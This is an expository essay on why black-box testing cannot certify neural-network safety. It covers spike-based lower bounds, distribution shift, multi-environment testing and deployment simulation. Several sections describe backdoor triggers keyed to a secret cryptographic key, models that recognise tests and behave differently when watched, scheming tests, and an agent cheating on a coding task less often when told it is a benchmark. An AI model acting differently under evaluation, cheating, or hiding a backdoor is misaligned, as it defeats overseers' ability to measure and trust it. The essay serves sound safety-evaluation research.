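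For polynomials of limited degree in yes-or-no variables, *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) shows that a deterministic method needs exactly as many tests as there are coefficients, and that a randomised one needs at least half as many. A quadratic polynomial in 100 such variables has 5,051 coefficients, so 5,051 tests are enough to know its value on all 2^100 inputs. A neural network with a few thousand weights is also described by a few thousand numbers, but there is no similar result showing that a few thousand tests are enough. Berner and colleagues prove that the number of tests for neural networks grows exponentially with the input dimension.

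### The theorem

The networks in question are ReLU networks. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. The last layer only adds up. The theorem applies to any class of functions on the unit cube that contains all ReLU networks with

- d inputs,
- L layers, where L is at least 3,
- at most 3d units in each layer, and
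- weights and biases limited by a number c.

The limit c applies to the ℓ^q norm of each layer's weights, and separately to the ℓ^q norm of its biases. This norm is the q-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power q. For q = 2 it is the square root of the sum of squares, and for q = ∞ it is the largest absolute value.

Suppose an algorithm uses n function values and reconstructs every function in the class with an error of at most ε at every input. Then

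n ≥ (Ω / (32dε))^d,

where

- Ω = c^L · d^(1 − 2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) if q ≤ 2, and
- Ω = c^L · (3d)^((L − 1)(1 − 2/q)) / 48 if q ≥ 2.

Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2^d, and doubling c multiplies it by 2^(dL), so depth is in the exponent as well as dimension.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound. For networks with at most B units per layer, (C/ε)^d values are enough, where C = √d · c^L for q ≤ 2 and C = d^(1 − 1/q) · c^L · B^((L − 1)(1 − 2/q)) for q ≥ 2. The method uses the regular grid that is optimal for Lipschitz functions, and applies the value at the centre of each cell to the whole cell. This works because limiting a network's weights limits how fast its output can change, to a rate of at most c^L when q ≤ 2. The two bounds agree on how n depends on ε, c and L, but differ by a factor that depends on d and q and is enormous in high dimensions.

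### A spike that the tests miss

The lower bound relies on a small network that is 0 everywhere except in a tiny cube. Berner and colleagues build this spike around a point y so that it extends a distance w in each direction.

1. For each coordinate i, one unit computes max(0, (x_i − y_i + w)/2) and another computes max(0, x_i − y_i). The first minus the second is 0 up to y_i − w, rises to w/2 at y_i, and then falls steadily. It is back to 0 at y_i + w and negative after that.
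2. The second layer adds up these d differences and subtracts (d − 1)w/2. No difference can exceed w/2, so the total is positive only if all of them are, which means that x is within w of y in every coordinate.
3. The ReLU turns every negative total into 0. What remains is a spike of height w/2 at y, and exactly 0 outside a cube of side 2w.
4. The other layers multiply the spike by a constant.

A third unit per coordinate supplies the constant that the second layer subtracts, which is why the theorem allows a width of 3d.

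Now suppose d = 2 and the tester has run 100 tests. If we cut the square into 11 × 11 = 121 cells, at least 21 of them contain no test. There is a network that has a spike inside one of these empty cells and is 0 everywhere else, so it returns 0 in all 100 tests. A network with the same spike pointing down does too. Because the algorithm gets the same test results for both networks, its error for one of them is at least the spike's height, as in the proof for Lipschitz functions. In d dimensions, cutting each side into N parts gives N^d cells, and any number of tests n below N^d leaves at least one cell empty.

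The hidden function h in the Lipschitz proof had to avoid every test point at once and could be very complicated. But the spike is a network of modest size, and its first layer needs only 45 units when d = 15.

Choosing each input after seeing the earlier results doesn't help the tester. As with Lipschitz functions, the tester's rule produces a fixed list of inputs as long as every result is 0, and the spike can be placed away from all of them. Berner and colleagues also prove the bound for randomised algorithms, by placing the spike in a random cell. They add that seeing derivatives as well as values doesn't help, since the derivatives at the tested points are also 0. This means a search that follows the gradient towards worse outputs has no direction to move in.

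### Two cases with fifteen inputs

One example is a network with d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, and layers 45 units wide. Its 15 inputs are very few compared with the 150,528 of a colour photograph.

In the first case, each single weight may be as large as 2 (q = ∞), and the tester wants an error of at most ε = 1/1024. The theorem then gives

n ≥ 2^15 · 2^105 · 45^75,

or about 10^160. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so the tester would need about as many function values as there are pairs of atoms.

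This number is so large partly because the networks' outputs can be large. If all 45 units of a layer carry a copy of the spike and every weight is 2, each unit of the next layer receives 90 times as much, and several such layers in a row produce outputs in the billions. An error of 1/1024 is a very strict demand for outputs of that size, but the bound is still nearly 10^25 when the tester accepts an error of one million. The bound is also large when the weights are small. If no weight may exceed 0.15, roughly the limit Berner and colleagues use in their experiments for starting weights in layers this wide, the bound at ε = 1/1024 is about 10^42.

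In the second case, the limit of 2 applies to the ℓ2 norm of a whole layer. A layer can then at most double the spike, and Ω is 128/24, or about 5.3. The theorem becomes n ≥ (0.0111/ε)^15. For any ε above about 0.011, this bound is less than 1, so it places no restriction on n. At ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 × 10^15.

Guaranteeing an error of 0.05 takes many more tests than the proof's lower bound. The proof loses several factors of two because it covers randomised methods and all error measures at once, and each factor is raised to the 15th power. If a fixed rule chooses the inputs, we can get a bound by counting cells directly. With these weights, a spike that fits into one of N^15 cells can have a height of 0.711/N, so guaranteeing an error below that takes at least N^15 tests. The table compares the results.

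| Permitted error ε | Lower bound from the theorem | Lower bound from counting cells (fixed rule) | Enough with a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 5 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^55 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^70 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^42 | 3 × 10^85 |

For a randomised method with a fixed number of tests, the same calculation gives about 9 × 10^37 tests at ε = 0.001. The number actually required is known only to within a very wide range, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither of their bounds is optimal. They say the upper bound is of merely academic interest in high dimensions, because even the lower bound is too many tests to run.

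### From reconstruction to certification

Someone testing a model usually wants to certify that its largest error is below some limit, not to reconstruct the model. Certification sounds easier because the answer is only yes or no. The theorem doesn't cover it, so the following argument is an inference from the spike construction.

Suppose the model's error, the gap between its output and the correct one, could be any function in the second class above. A perfect model has an error of 0 everywhere. The tester wants to certify models whose error never exceeds 0.1. If we divide the cube into 7^15 cells, about 4.7 trillion, a spike that fits inside one cell can reach 0.1016, just over the limit.

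A useful procedure should pass the perfect model with a probability of at least 95%, and pass a model with such a spike with a probability of at most 5%. If it tests n inputs on the perfect model, some cell has a probability of at most n/7^15 of being visited. If the spike is in that cell, the procedure gets only zeros unless it visits the cell, so it passes the faulty model with a probability of at least 0.95 − n/7^15. For this to be at most 5%, n must be at least 0.9 × 7^15, or about 4.3 trillion, which means testing nearly every cell. Choosing the inputs randomly or adaptively doesn't lower this number.

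A statistician can still bound this model's failure rate. If all inputs are equally likely, the failing region has a probability of less than 1 in 4.7 trillion. After 299 tests without a failure, the statistician certifies that p is at most 1%, which is true. The certifier needs trillions of tests to rule out a failure that a random user would almost never meet but an attacker might find.

### Spikes in an experiment

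Berner and colleagues checked whether ordinary training runs into this problem. They generated 40 "teacher" networks with five layers of 32 units and random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained "student" networks to imitate them from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They did this for one- and three-dimensional inputs, three student widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 8,640 training runs. They compared each student with its teacher at about 16.8 million random points.

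The largest error was clearly greater than the average error throughout. With one input, the largest error seemed to stop improving as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, eleven times the average of 0.00024, because the teacher had narrow spikes between the samples. In a separate demonstration, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19.

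These results show that random networks can have spikes that nobody put there on purpose, and that training misses them. They don't show how the number of samples needed grows with dimension, because they cover only one and three input dimensions. In three dimensions, even 16.8 million points give only about 256 per axis, so the measured maximum may be below the true one.

### Averages are far cheaper

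Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, had already compared how many function values are needed for a uniform guarantee and for two kinds of average. They studied classes of functions that networks can approximate well. A function belongs to the class with rate α if, for every number W, some ReLU network with at most W nonzero weights comes within W^(−α) of it at every input. A large α means that small networks are already very accurate. They asked how fast the error can fall as the number of function values n grows. If the best method has an error proportional to n^(−β), then β is the best rate.

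For the uniform error, with networks of at most ℓ layers (ℓ ≥ 3) and weights below a fixed limit, the best rate is exactly

β = (1/d) · α / (α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. It is always below 1/d, however large α is. If the depth is unlimited, β is 0, and no power of n describes any progress at all. Randomised methods have the same rate as deterministic ones. For classical smooth functions the corresponding rate is α/d, where α is the degree of smoothness, so a function that is easier to approximate also takes fewer samples. For networks a good approximation may exist without any method being able to find it from a reasonable number of samples. This is the "theory-to-practice gap" of the title, a term that Adcock and Dexter had coined after observing it in experiments.

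The mean-square error averages the squared error over all inputs, so a narrow spike adds little to it. For this error, Grohs and Voigtlaender found that the best rate is close to 1/2 for large α if the depth is unlimited, and at most 3/2 otherwise. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowered the limit of 3/2 to 1/2 + 1/d. The proof needs only one spike in a random place. For any choice of n test points, at least half of the cube consists of inputs that differ from each test point by more than n^(−1/d)/4 in at least one coordinate. For a million points in 15 dimensions, that distance is about 0.1, which leaves plenty of room for a spike.

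The function's average is the quantity closest to a failure rate, and plain Monte Carlo estimates it with a convergence rate of 1/2 in every dimension. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that no method has a convergence rate above 2 on their class of functions, or above 1 if the depth is unlimited. The table shows what these limits mean for d = 15.

| What the tester wants to know | Limit on the rate | Growth in n when the error shrinks tenfold |
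|---|---|---|
| The function at every input | 1/d | at least 10^15 times |
| The function, in mean square | 1/2 + 1/d | at least 58 times |
| Its average, networks of limited depth | 2 | at least 3.2 times |
| Its average, networks of unlimited depth | 1 | at least 10 times |
| Its average, by plain Monte Carlo | 1/2 (achieved) | 100 times |

Only the first two rows depend on d, and the second barely does. Estimating an average therefore takes a manageable number of tests in any dimension. Knowing that a network approximates the function well can improve on Monte Carlo, but only by a limited power of n. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes a million tests at rate 1/2, a thousand at rate 1 and about 32 at rate 2.

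Randomised methods can get close to rate 1 when α is large. Their guaranteed rate is 1/2 plus the rate for mean-square reconstruction. This is the rate one would expect from the two-step method described for Bakhvalov's smooth functions, which first approximates the function and then samples the remainder. Grohs and Voigtlaender warn that their proof shows only that such a method exists. The method may take far too long to run.

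The improvement also doesn't apply directly to the failure rate p, because ReLU networks are continuous and can't closely match the jumps of a failure indicator. A tester could use the better rate for a ramp that bounds the indicator from above, but estimating p itself still takes as many tests as random testing does.

### Smoother networks and exact values

The spike relies on the kinks in ReLU networks. In *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) replaced the ReLU with its square, which has no kinks, and built a smooth bump instead of a spike. For networks of at least five layers and limited depth, they proved that the best uniform rate is still positive but never above 8/d. This limit is weaker than 1/d and would allow a rate of about 0.53 in 15 dimensions. For a colour photograph with 150,528 coordinates, the difference has no practical effect, since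 reducing the error tenfold would still multiply the number of tests by at least 10^18,816.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner studied the case where the input is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point of a region, so each input has infinitely many coordinates. They found that the best rate is 0 for uniform error and at most 1/2 for mean-square error.

This kind of proof is harder for networks that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A tanh network can't be exactly 0 on a whole region unless it is 0 everywhere, so the bump slightly affects every test result, however far away the test is. But computers round numbers, and *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) assumes that values below a certain threshold are rounded to 0. The construction starts with a broad bump that is positive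 near its centre and negative elsewhere, then applies x → tanh(ax) repeatedly, with a > 1. This drives positive values towards some number x* and negative ones towards −x*. Adding x* at the end gives a narrow bump surrounded by values that are almost 0.

Their example has 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45, weights of at most 2 and a rounding threshold of 10^(−69). Even 10^71 tests, adaptive or random, leave a worst-case error of at least 0.49. With a threshold of 10^(−306), close to the smallest numbers standard computer arithmetic can represent, a similar result holds for up to 10^13 tests.

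The need for exponentially many tests depends on the rounding. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that exact values at almost any choice of 2P + 1 points determine a tanh network with P weights and biases. The network in the example has 21,466 weights and biases, so 42,933 exact values would fix its output at every input. The input dimension d affects the number of tests only through P.

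That approach requires extraordinary precision. For any two networks in a suitably restricted set, the largest difference between their outputs on any input is at most 1/κ times the largest difference at the tested points, where κ is a positive constant. The theorem doesn't establish how small κ is. The first paper constructs networks that differ by at most 2 × 10^(−69) at all tested points and by about 0.5 somewhere else. If the set includes networks close to these, κ can't be much larger than 4 × 10^(−69), and the tester would have to measure each output to about 70 decimal places. For ReLU networks, even perfect precision wouldn't help, because the spike is exactly 0 at the tested points.

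### What the tester may know besides the tests

All these lower bounds show only that each method does badly on at least one network in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether this is typical. Whether training tends to produce such networks has to be determined empirically, not from the theorems.

The classes are also very large because they contain every network of a given size, which is the right assumption for a tester who knows only the architecture. Berner and colleagues point out that knowing more can remove the difficulty. For instance, if the tester knows that a polynomial approximates the function well, they only need to find that polynomial, which takes a manageable number of samples. But the tester needs a reason independent of the tests to believe that such a polynomial exists, because a spike in an untested cell would not change the test results.

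The other assumption is that the tester sees only function values. This is true of a customer who uses a model over the internet, or an attacker who tries to copy it through queries, but not of the developer, who has the weights. In the spike network, a developer who knew what to look for could work out the spike's location from the first layer without running any tests, because dividing the bias of the right unit by its weight gives −y_i. In a large trained network, the weights are much harder to interpret.

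## When test inputs and deployment inputs differ

Random testing certifies a failure rate only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Testers often write the prompts themselves or reuse a benchmark, so their prompts may differ from what users send. How well the certified rate predicts failures in deployment depends on how much the two distributions differ, and on whether the model tends to fail on inputs that are more or less common in deployment than in testing.

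### How far a test result carries over

Let p_test be the failure rate on test inputs and p_dep the failure rate in deployment. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing. Each failing input then adds at most B times as much to p_dep as to p_test, so

p_dep ≤ B · p_test.

To show that p_dep is at most p0, the tester has to show that p_test is at most p0/B, which takes about 3B/p0 tests with no failures. With B = 10 and p0 = 1%, that is 2,995 tests instead of 299. A tester who knows only B can't do better, because all the failures may occur on inputs that are exactly B times as likely in deployment as in testing. If some deployment inputs never occur in testing, B is infinite and the rule gives no bound.

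The number of tests for a single distribution doesn't depend on the input dimension d, but B usually does. Suppose each input consists of d independent yes-or-no coordinates, and each coordinate is "yes" with probability 50% in testing and 50.5% in deployment. A tester would need about 40,000 inputs to notice the change in any one coordinate. But each "yes" makes an input 1.01 times as likely in deployment, and these ratios multiply. For an input of 1,000 yeses, the ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

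This figure is too pessimistic because it applies to only one input out of 2^1000. For about two thirds of the test inputs, the ratio is between 0.7 and 1.3. A tester who knows both distributions can calculate the worst case directly. For a given p_test, the deployment failure rate is highest if the model fails on the inputs with the most yeses. The table compares the two calculations for p0 = 1% at 95% confidence.

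| Coordinates that change | Largest ratio B | Clean tests needed, knowing only B | Clean tests needed, knowing both distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 809 | about 390 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 6.3 million | about 730 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^43 | 5 × 10^45 | about 6,800 |
| 150,528 | 10^650 | 10^653 | about 11 billion |

Even the last column grows quickly once there are as many coordinates as in a colour photograph. The small changes then add up to a large one, and counting the yeses would tell a test input from a deployment input 97% of the time. Only coordinates whose distribution changes count towards d here. Coordinates that have the same distribution in testing and deployment, and are independent of the rest, don't affect the ratio, even if there are 150,000 of them.

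Real inputs don't have independent coordinates, and a tester rarely knows the deployment distribution well enough to calculate B.

### A trigger that the tests miss

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by Srivastava (2026), states the pessimistic view as theorems. It considers a model that behaves differently on a certain set of inputs, called the trigger. Let q_test be the probability that a test input is in the trigger and q_dep the probability that a deployment input is. In one of the preprint's examples, a self-driving car has hardly any snow in its test data, and its buyer lives where it snows all winter.

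Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on all others. If a failure has loss 1 and anything else has loss 0, the average loss in deployment is p_dep. The tester draws n random test inputs and estimates this average. For any method of estimation, there is a model on which the expected error is at least

(q_dep · L / 4) · (1 − q_test)^n.

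The proof compares two models.

1. A safe model has no trigger. An unsafe model gives the same answers as the safe one except on trigger inputs.
2. All n test inputs miss the trigger with probability (1 − q_test)^n. The tester then gets the same results from both models and has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The models' average losses in deployment differ by at least q_dep · L. A single estimate can't be close to both, and its errors on the two models add up to at least this difference.
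4. On one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least half the difference, multiplied by the probability in step 2.

Srivastava's version of the last step is slightly cruder and loses a factor of two, which is why the formula has a 4.

Suppose the trigger accounts for one in a million test inputs (q_test = 10^-6) and a tenth of deployment inputs (q_dep = 0.1), and the loss gap L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is still at least about 0.023, or 0.045 with the sharper step. Guessing a failure rate of 5% without running any tests would give an error of 0.05 for either model, so 100,000 tests are barely better than a guess.

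The tester needs about three million tests to hit this trigger at least once with 95% probability. The transfer rule gives the same number. Some inputs must be at least 100,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, and with B = 100,000, it takes about three million tests without a failure to certify a deployment failure rate of at most 10%. The theorem and the zero-failure rule express the same relationship between failure rate and number of tests.

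Both models in the proof are hypothetical, and Srivastava notes that the bounds don't imply that trained models typically have such triggers. The gap in the snow example is also easy to close, because a tester who thinks of snow can include it in the tests. The bound matters when test and deployment inputs differ in ways that nobody thought of or that somebody is trying to keep secret.

### Adaptive tests, secret keys and probes

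A tester who may choose any input, and may look at earlier answers first, doesn't have to wait for snow to turn up. For such testers Srivastava proves a much weaker bound,

(q_test · L / 4) · (1 − n · q_test).

With the same numbers, it comes to about 0.0000002. In the proof, the trigger is a random set of inputs that includes each input with probability q_test, so no strategy for choosing test inputs can do better than picking them at random. But deployment inputs also hit the trigger with probability q_test, so on average the unsafe model fails as rarely in deployment as in testing. Srivastava says this is why the bound is of order q_test and not q_dep.

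The construction fixes the deployment distribution without regard to the trigger. If an attacker knew the trigger and sent only the trigger, the same counting argument would give a lower bound proportional to L, without the factor q_test.

Srivastava uses cryptography to create a large gap. Each input consists of a request and a code, and the model misbehaves only if a certain function turns the code into the request. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. If requests and codes are 256 bits long, a random pair matches with probability 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Whoever holds the key can produce a matching code for any request, so q_dep can be 1. Without the key, a tester with a realistic amount of computing time has almost no chance of telling this model from a safe one, however they choose their inputs.

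The result assumes that functions of this kind exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute the function, since otherwise they could pick any code, compute the matching request and trigger the behaviour at once. This scenario involves a developer who deliberately builds a back door, or someone who tampers with the model, rather than a fault that arises by accident in training.

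The preprint's positive result is for a tester who can look inside the model with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether an input belongs to the trigger. If the probe correctly flags a share α1 of trigger inputs and correctly passes a share α0 of the others, its quality is γ = α0 + α1 − 1. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, Srivastava's formula asks for

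18 / (γ²ε²) · ln(12/δ)

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. A probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input would need about 1.2 million of each for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The formula doesn't contain q_test, but it assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is on a trigger that may never have appeared in a test. It also assumes that the tester has a sample of deployment inputs, and with that they can run the model and count the failures, which takes 18,445 runs by Hoeffding's inequality. The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the average loss on trigger inputs from the test sample but calculates the precision as if every test input counted towards that average. At q_test = 10^-6, 1.2 million test inputs contain about one trigger.

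### Testing for many environments at once

Sometimes the tester knows what deployment may look like. For example, a company that sells the same assistant to hospitals, banks and schools may have a good idea of what each group asks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, call each such distribution of inputs an environment. They ask how many tests it takes to estimate the failure rate in each of m environments to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ that all m estimates are that accurate.

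If the environments have no inputs in common, good results in one are no evidence of good results in another. In one example, every environment consists of a single question, and the model's error rate on each question is slightly above or below one half. The number of tests then has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε². This holds even if the tester only wants the failure rate in the worst environment, because the tester doesn't know which one that is.

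Overlap between environments reduces the cost. The tester draws all the inputs from one shared distribution Q and uses importance weights to estimate the failure rate in each environment from the same runs. The precision for an environment P depends on the average squared weight. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = E[(P(x)/Q(x))²] − 1, with x drawn from Q,

which is zero if P and Q are the same. A good Q keeps this number low for every environment at once. The χ²-radius V is the lowest value that the tester can achieve for the worst-covered environment. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

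(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²

is enough. For m identical environments, V is 0. For m environments without any common inputs, V is m − 1, and sharing the tests saves nothing.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of users, and each group asks about a different half of a long list of topics. If the tester draws topics evenly from the whole list, every weight is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Ignoring constants, this takes about 1/500 as many tests as sampling each group separately. No method can avoid the factor ln(m/δ) altogether, because Wu and colleagues construct families of this kind in which every method, adaptive or not, needs a number of tests at least proportional to ln(m)/ε².

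The χ²-radius depends on typical weights more than on the largest one. In the example with 1,000 coordinates that change from 50% to 50.5%, B is 21,000 but the χ² divergence is only 0.105. A tester who knew both distributions could therefore estimate the deployment rate almost as accurately from test inputs as from the same number of deployment inputs.

Wu and colleagues also prove that testers need a number of tests proportional to V/ε², but only when the testers' own inputs cover every environment reasonably well. Without this condition, V can overstate the number of tests needed. For example, an environment may differ from Q only on inputs so rare that they can hardly affect the failure rate, yet the weights on those inputs may be large enough to make V enormous.

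The method even works for some infinite families of environments. Suppose an input has k yes-or-no coordinates, each "yes" with the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The number of tests needed to cover all these environments grows only slightly faster than √k. But if each coordinate can have its own probability, then for each of the 2^k inputs, the family includes a distribution that always produces that input. No two of these distributions share an input, so the number of tests grows like 2^k. The number of tests therefore depends on how freely the deployment distribution may vary, and assuming nothing about that distribution amounts to requiring a uniform guarantee.

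### Capabilities defined by a rule

Claims like "this model can add" are about every sum, not an average over sums. Wu and colleagues model this case with a Boolean circuit that takes k bits and outputs "yes" on inputs where the model fails. The tester wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. They prove that no method using at most 2^(k−2)/(2M + 1) tests can do this with probability 2/3 on every circuit.

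The proof uses two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, starting at a random place. The second circuit is small because it only has to compare its input with two fixed numbers. The tests will probably all miss the interval where it fails. When the task is adding two 32-bit numbers, the input has 64 bits, so k is 64, and even 2.3 trillion tests can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that gets two million sums wrong.

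The two million sums are about one in 10^13 of all possible sums, so a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% would be true for both models. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, although Wu and colleagues expect similar results for them. The spike that Berner and colleagues built from ReLU units works in much the same way.

Some rules are easy to certify. A parity function tells whether the number of ones among certain coordinates is odd, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a model computes some parity function, ten random tests will therefore expose a wrong one with probability above 99.9%. This works only because the tester knows beforehand that the model's errors can't be rare.

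### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently depending on whether a conversation looks like a test. If it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, the tests will almost never include the inputs on which it fails.

Models can often tell test inputs from deployment inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues recorded conversations and test runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked a separate copy of the model which were tests. Across six groups of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

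One group contained about 10,000 runs that test for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't share. The copy judged about one in 10,000 of these runs to be real use, compared with 94.6% of real conversations. If GPT-5.2 misbehaved exactly when a conversation looked real to it, q_test would be about 0.0001 and q_dep about 0.95. There would then be a 37% chance that none of the runs in the group would show the behaviour.

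That model is hypothetical, however. The copy classified finished transcripts when asked to, which shows that it can classify them but not how the model reasons while it works. In 26.8% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. Models that recognise a test also vary a good deal in how they behave.

OpenAI researchers compared six models on a safety test and in similar situations in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether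 they noticed they were being tested. Those that correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that took the warnings for malicious instructions to resist.

These figures alone could mean that the situations that led to wrong guesses were harder. But Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompts, and found that telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test moved the success rate strongly in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, but the comparison shows that a failure rate measured in tests can be too high as well as too low.

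A small experiment on a newer Anthropic model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task that offers an easy way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

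Developers can also check whether a model internally distinguishes test inputs from deployment inputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined. The probes scored above 0.7 on every model, where guessing gives 0.5, but 0.7 is far from perfect. Anthropic tried suppressing this internal signal in Claude Opus 4.6. In the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions, and little effect on other evaluations. The increases might mean the model is less safe in real use than in tests. They might also mean that considering whether a prompt is a test helps the model detect misuse, in which case the suppression removed a safeguard that works in real use too. For the later Claude Sonnet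 5, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour, although mentions of being tested were much more common than in earlier models.

A model can have a strong trigger of this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test, and that adjusting its internal activity made it behave in tests as it did with real users. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

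There is good evidence that recent models can recognise many tests, but the evidence on how much this changes their behaviour is mixed. None of these studies found a model like the one in Srivastava's example, which is safe in tests and dangerous in most real conversations. But a tester can't rule out such a model by running more tests of the kind that models recognise. According to Infobae, OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, so a test that looks realistic to one model may not look realistic to the next.

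### Testing on real conversations

The most direct reply to the pessimistic view is to draw test inputs from deployment. If the test and deployment distributions are the same, B is 1 and the zero-failure rule applies without correction.

Before a release, the closest substitute for deployment inputs is traffic from the previous model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with those measured after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

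Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, because users' prompts changed between releases. For these 20 behaviours, the change in traffic therefore mattered far less than a worst-case B would suggest. The researchers warn against assuming the same when a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

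The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' replies. When they gave that model the original conversation, the code files and a record of past replies, a GPT-5.4 classifier could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones.

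Outsiders don't have access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. When the same researchers tried it, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI suggests that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive topics, and that chatbot use has changed since then. Even OpenAI's own sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed the use of their data.

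Realistic inputs don't make rare failures easier to find. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

After release, the developer can sample the new model's own conversations, and the simple count is valid for the period sampled. The developer has to repeat the count because usage changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rates for a typical category varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this.

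The drawback is that users have already received the answers. A model that fails at exactly the rate p0 will fail three times on average in the 3/p0 conversations the developer has to grade. If the developer grades only one conversation in a thousand, users will have had about 3,000 failures by then. Releasing the model to a small group first limits the damage, but that group's requests may differ from everyone else's, in which case the tester again needs a value for B.

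## Estimating failure rates from the model's internals

A model's weights fix its answer to every input, so together with a chosen input distribution and grader, they determine the failure rate p. A developer who holds the weights could compute p exactly by running the model on every possible prompt, given unlimited computing time. Because this developer lacks computing time rather than information, the lower bounds on the number of function values needed don't apply.

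### The cost of an exact answer

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that proves statements about ReLU networks by deciding whether any input in a given region leads to an output in another given region. They showed that this problem is NP-complete, and no known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

Logic puzzles show where the difficulty comes from. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution gives each variable the value 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every clause is true. A network can check a proposed solution with three simple parts:

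- "Not A" is 1 − A.
- A clause with entries a, b and c is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is.
- The whole puzzle, if it has m clauses that add up to s, is max(0, s − m + 1). This is 1 if every clause is 1, and 0 otherwise.

If an output of 1 counts as a failure, the network fails on exactly the solutions of the puzzle. A puzzle with 200 variables and 800 clauses becomes a network with 200 inputs and 801 ReLU units. A method that quickly finds failures in any network built this way would therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind.

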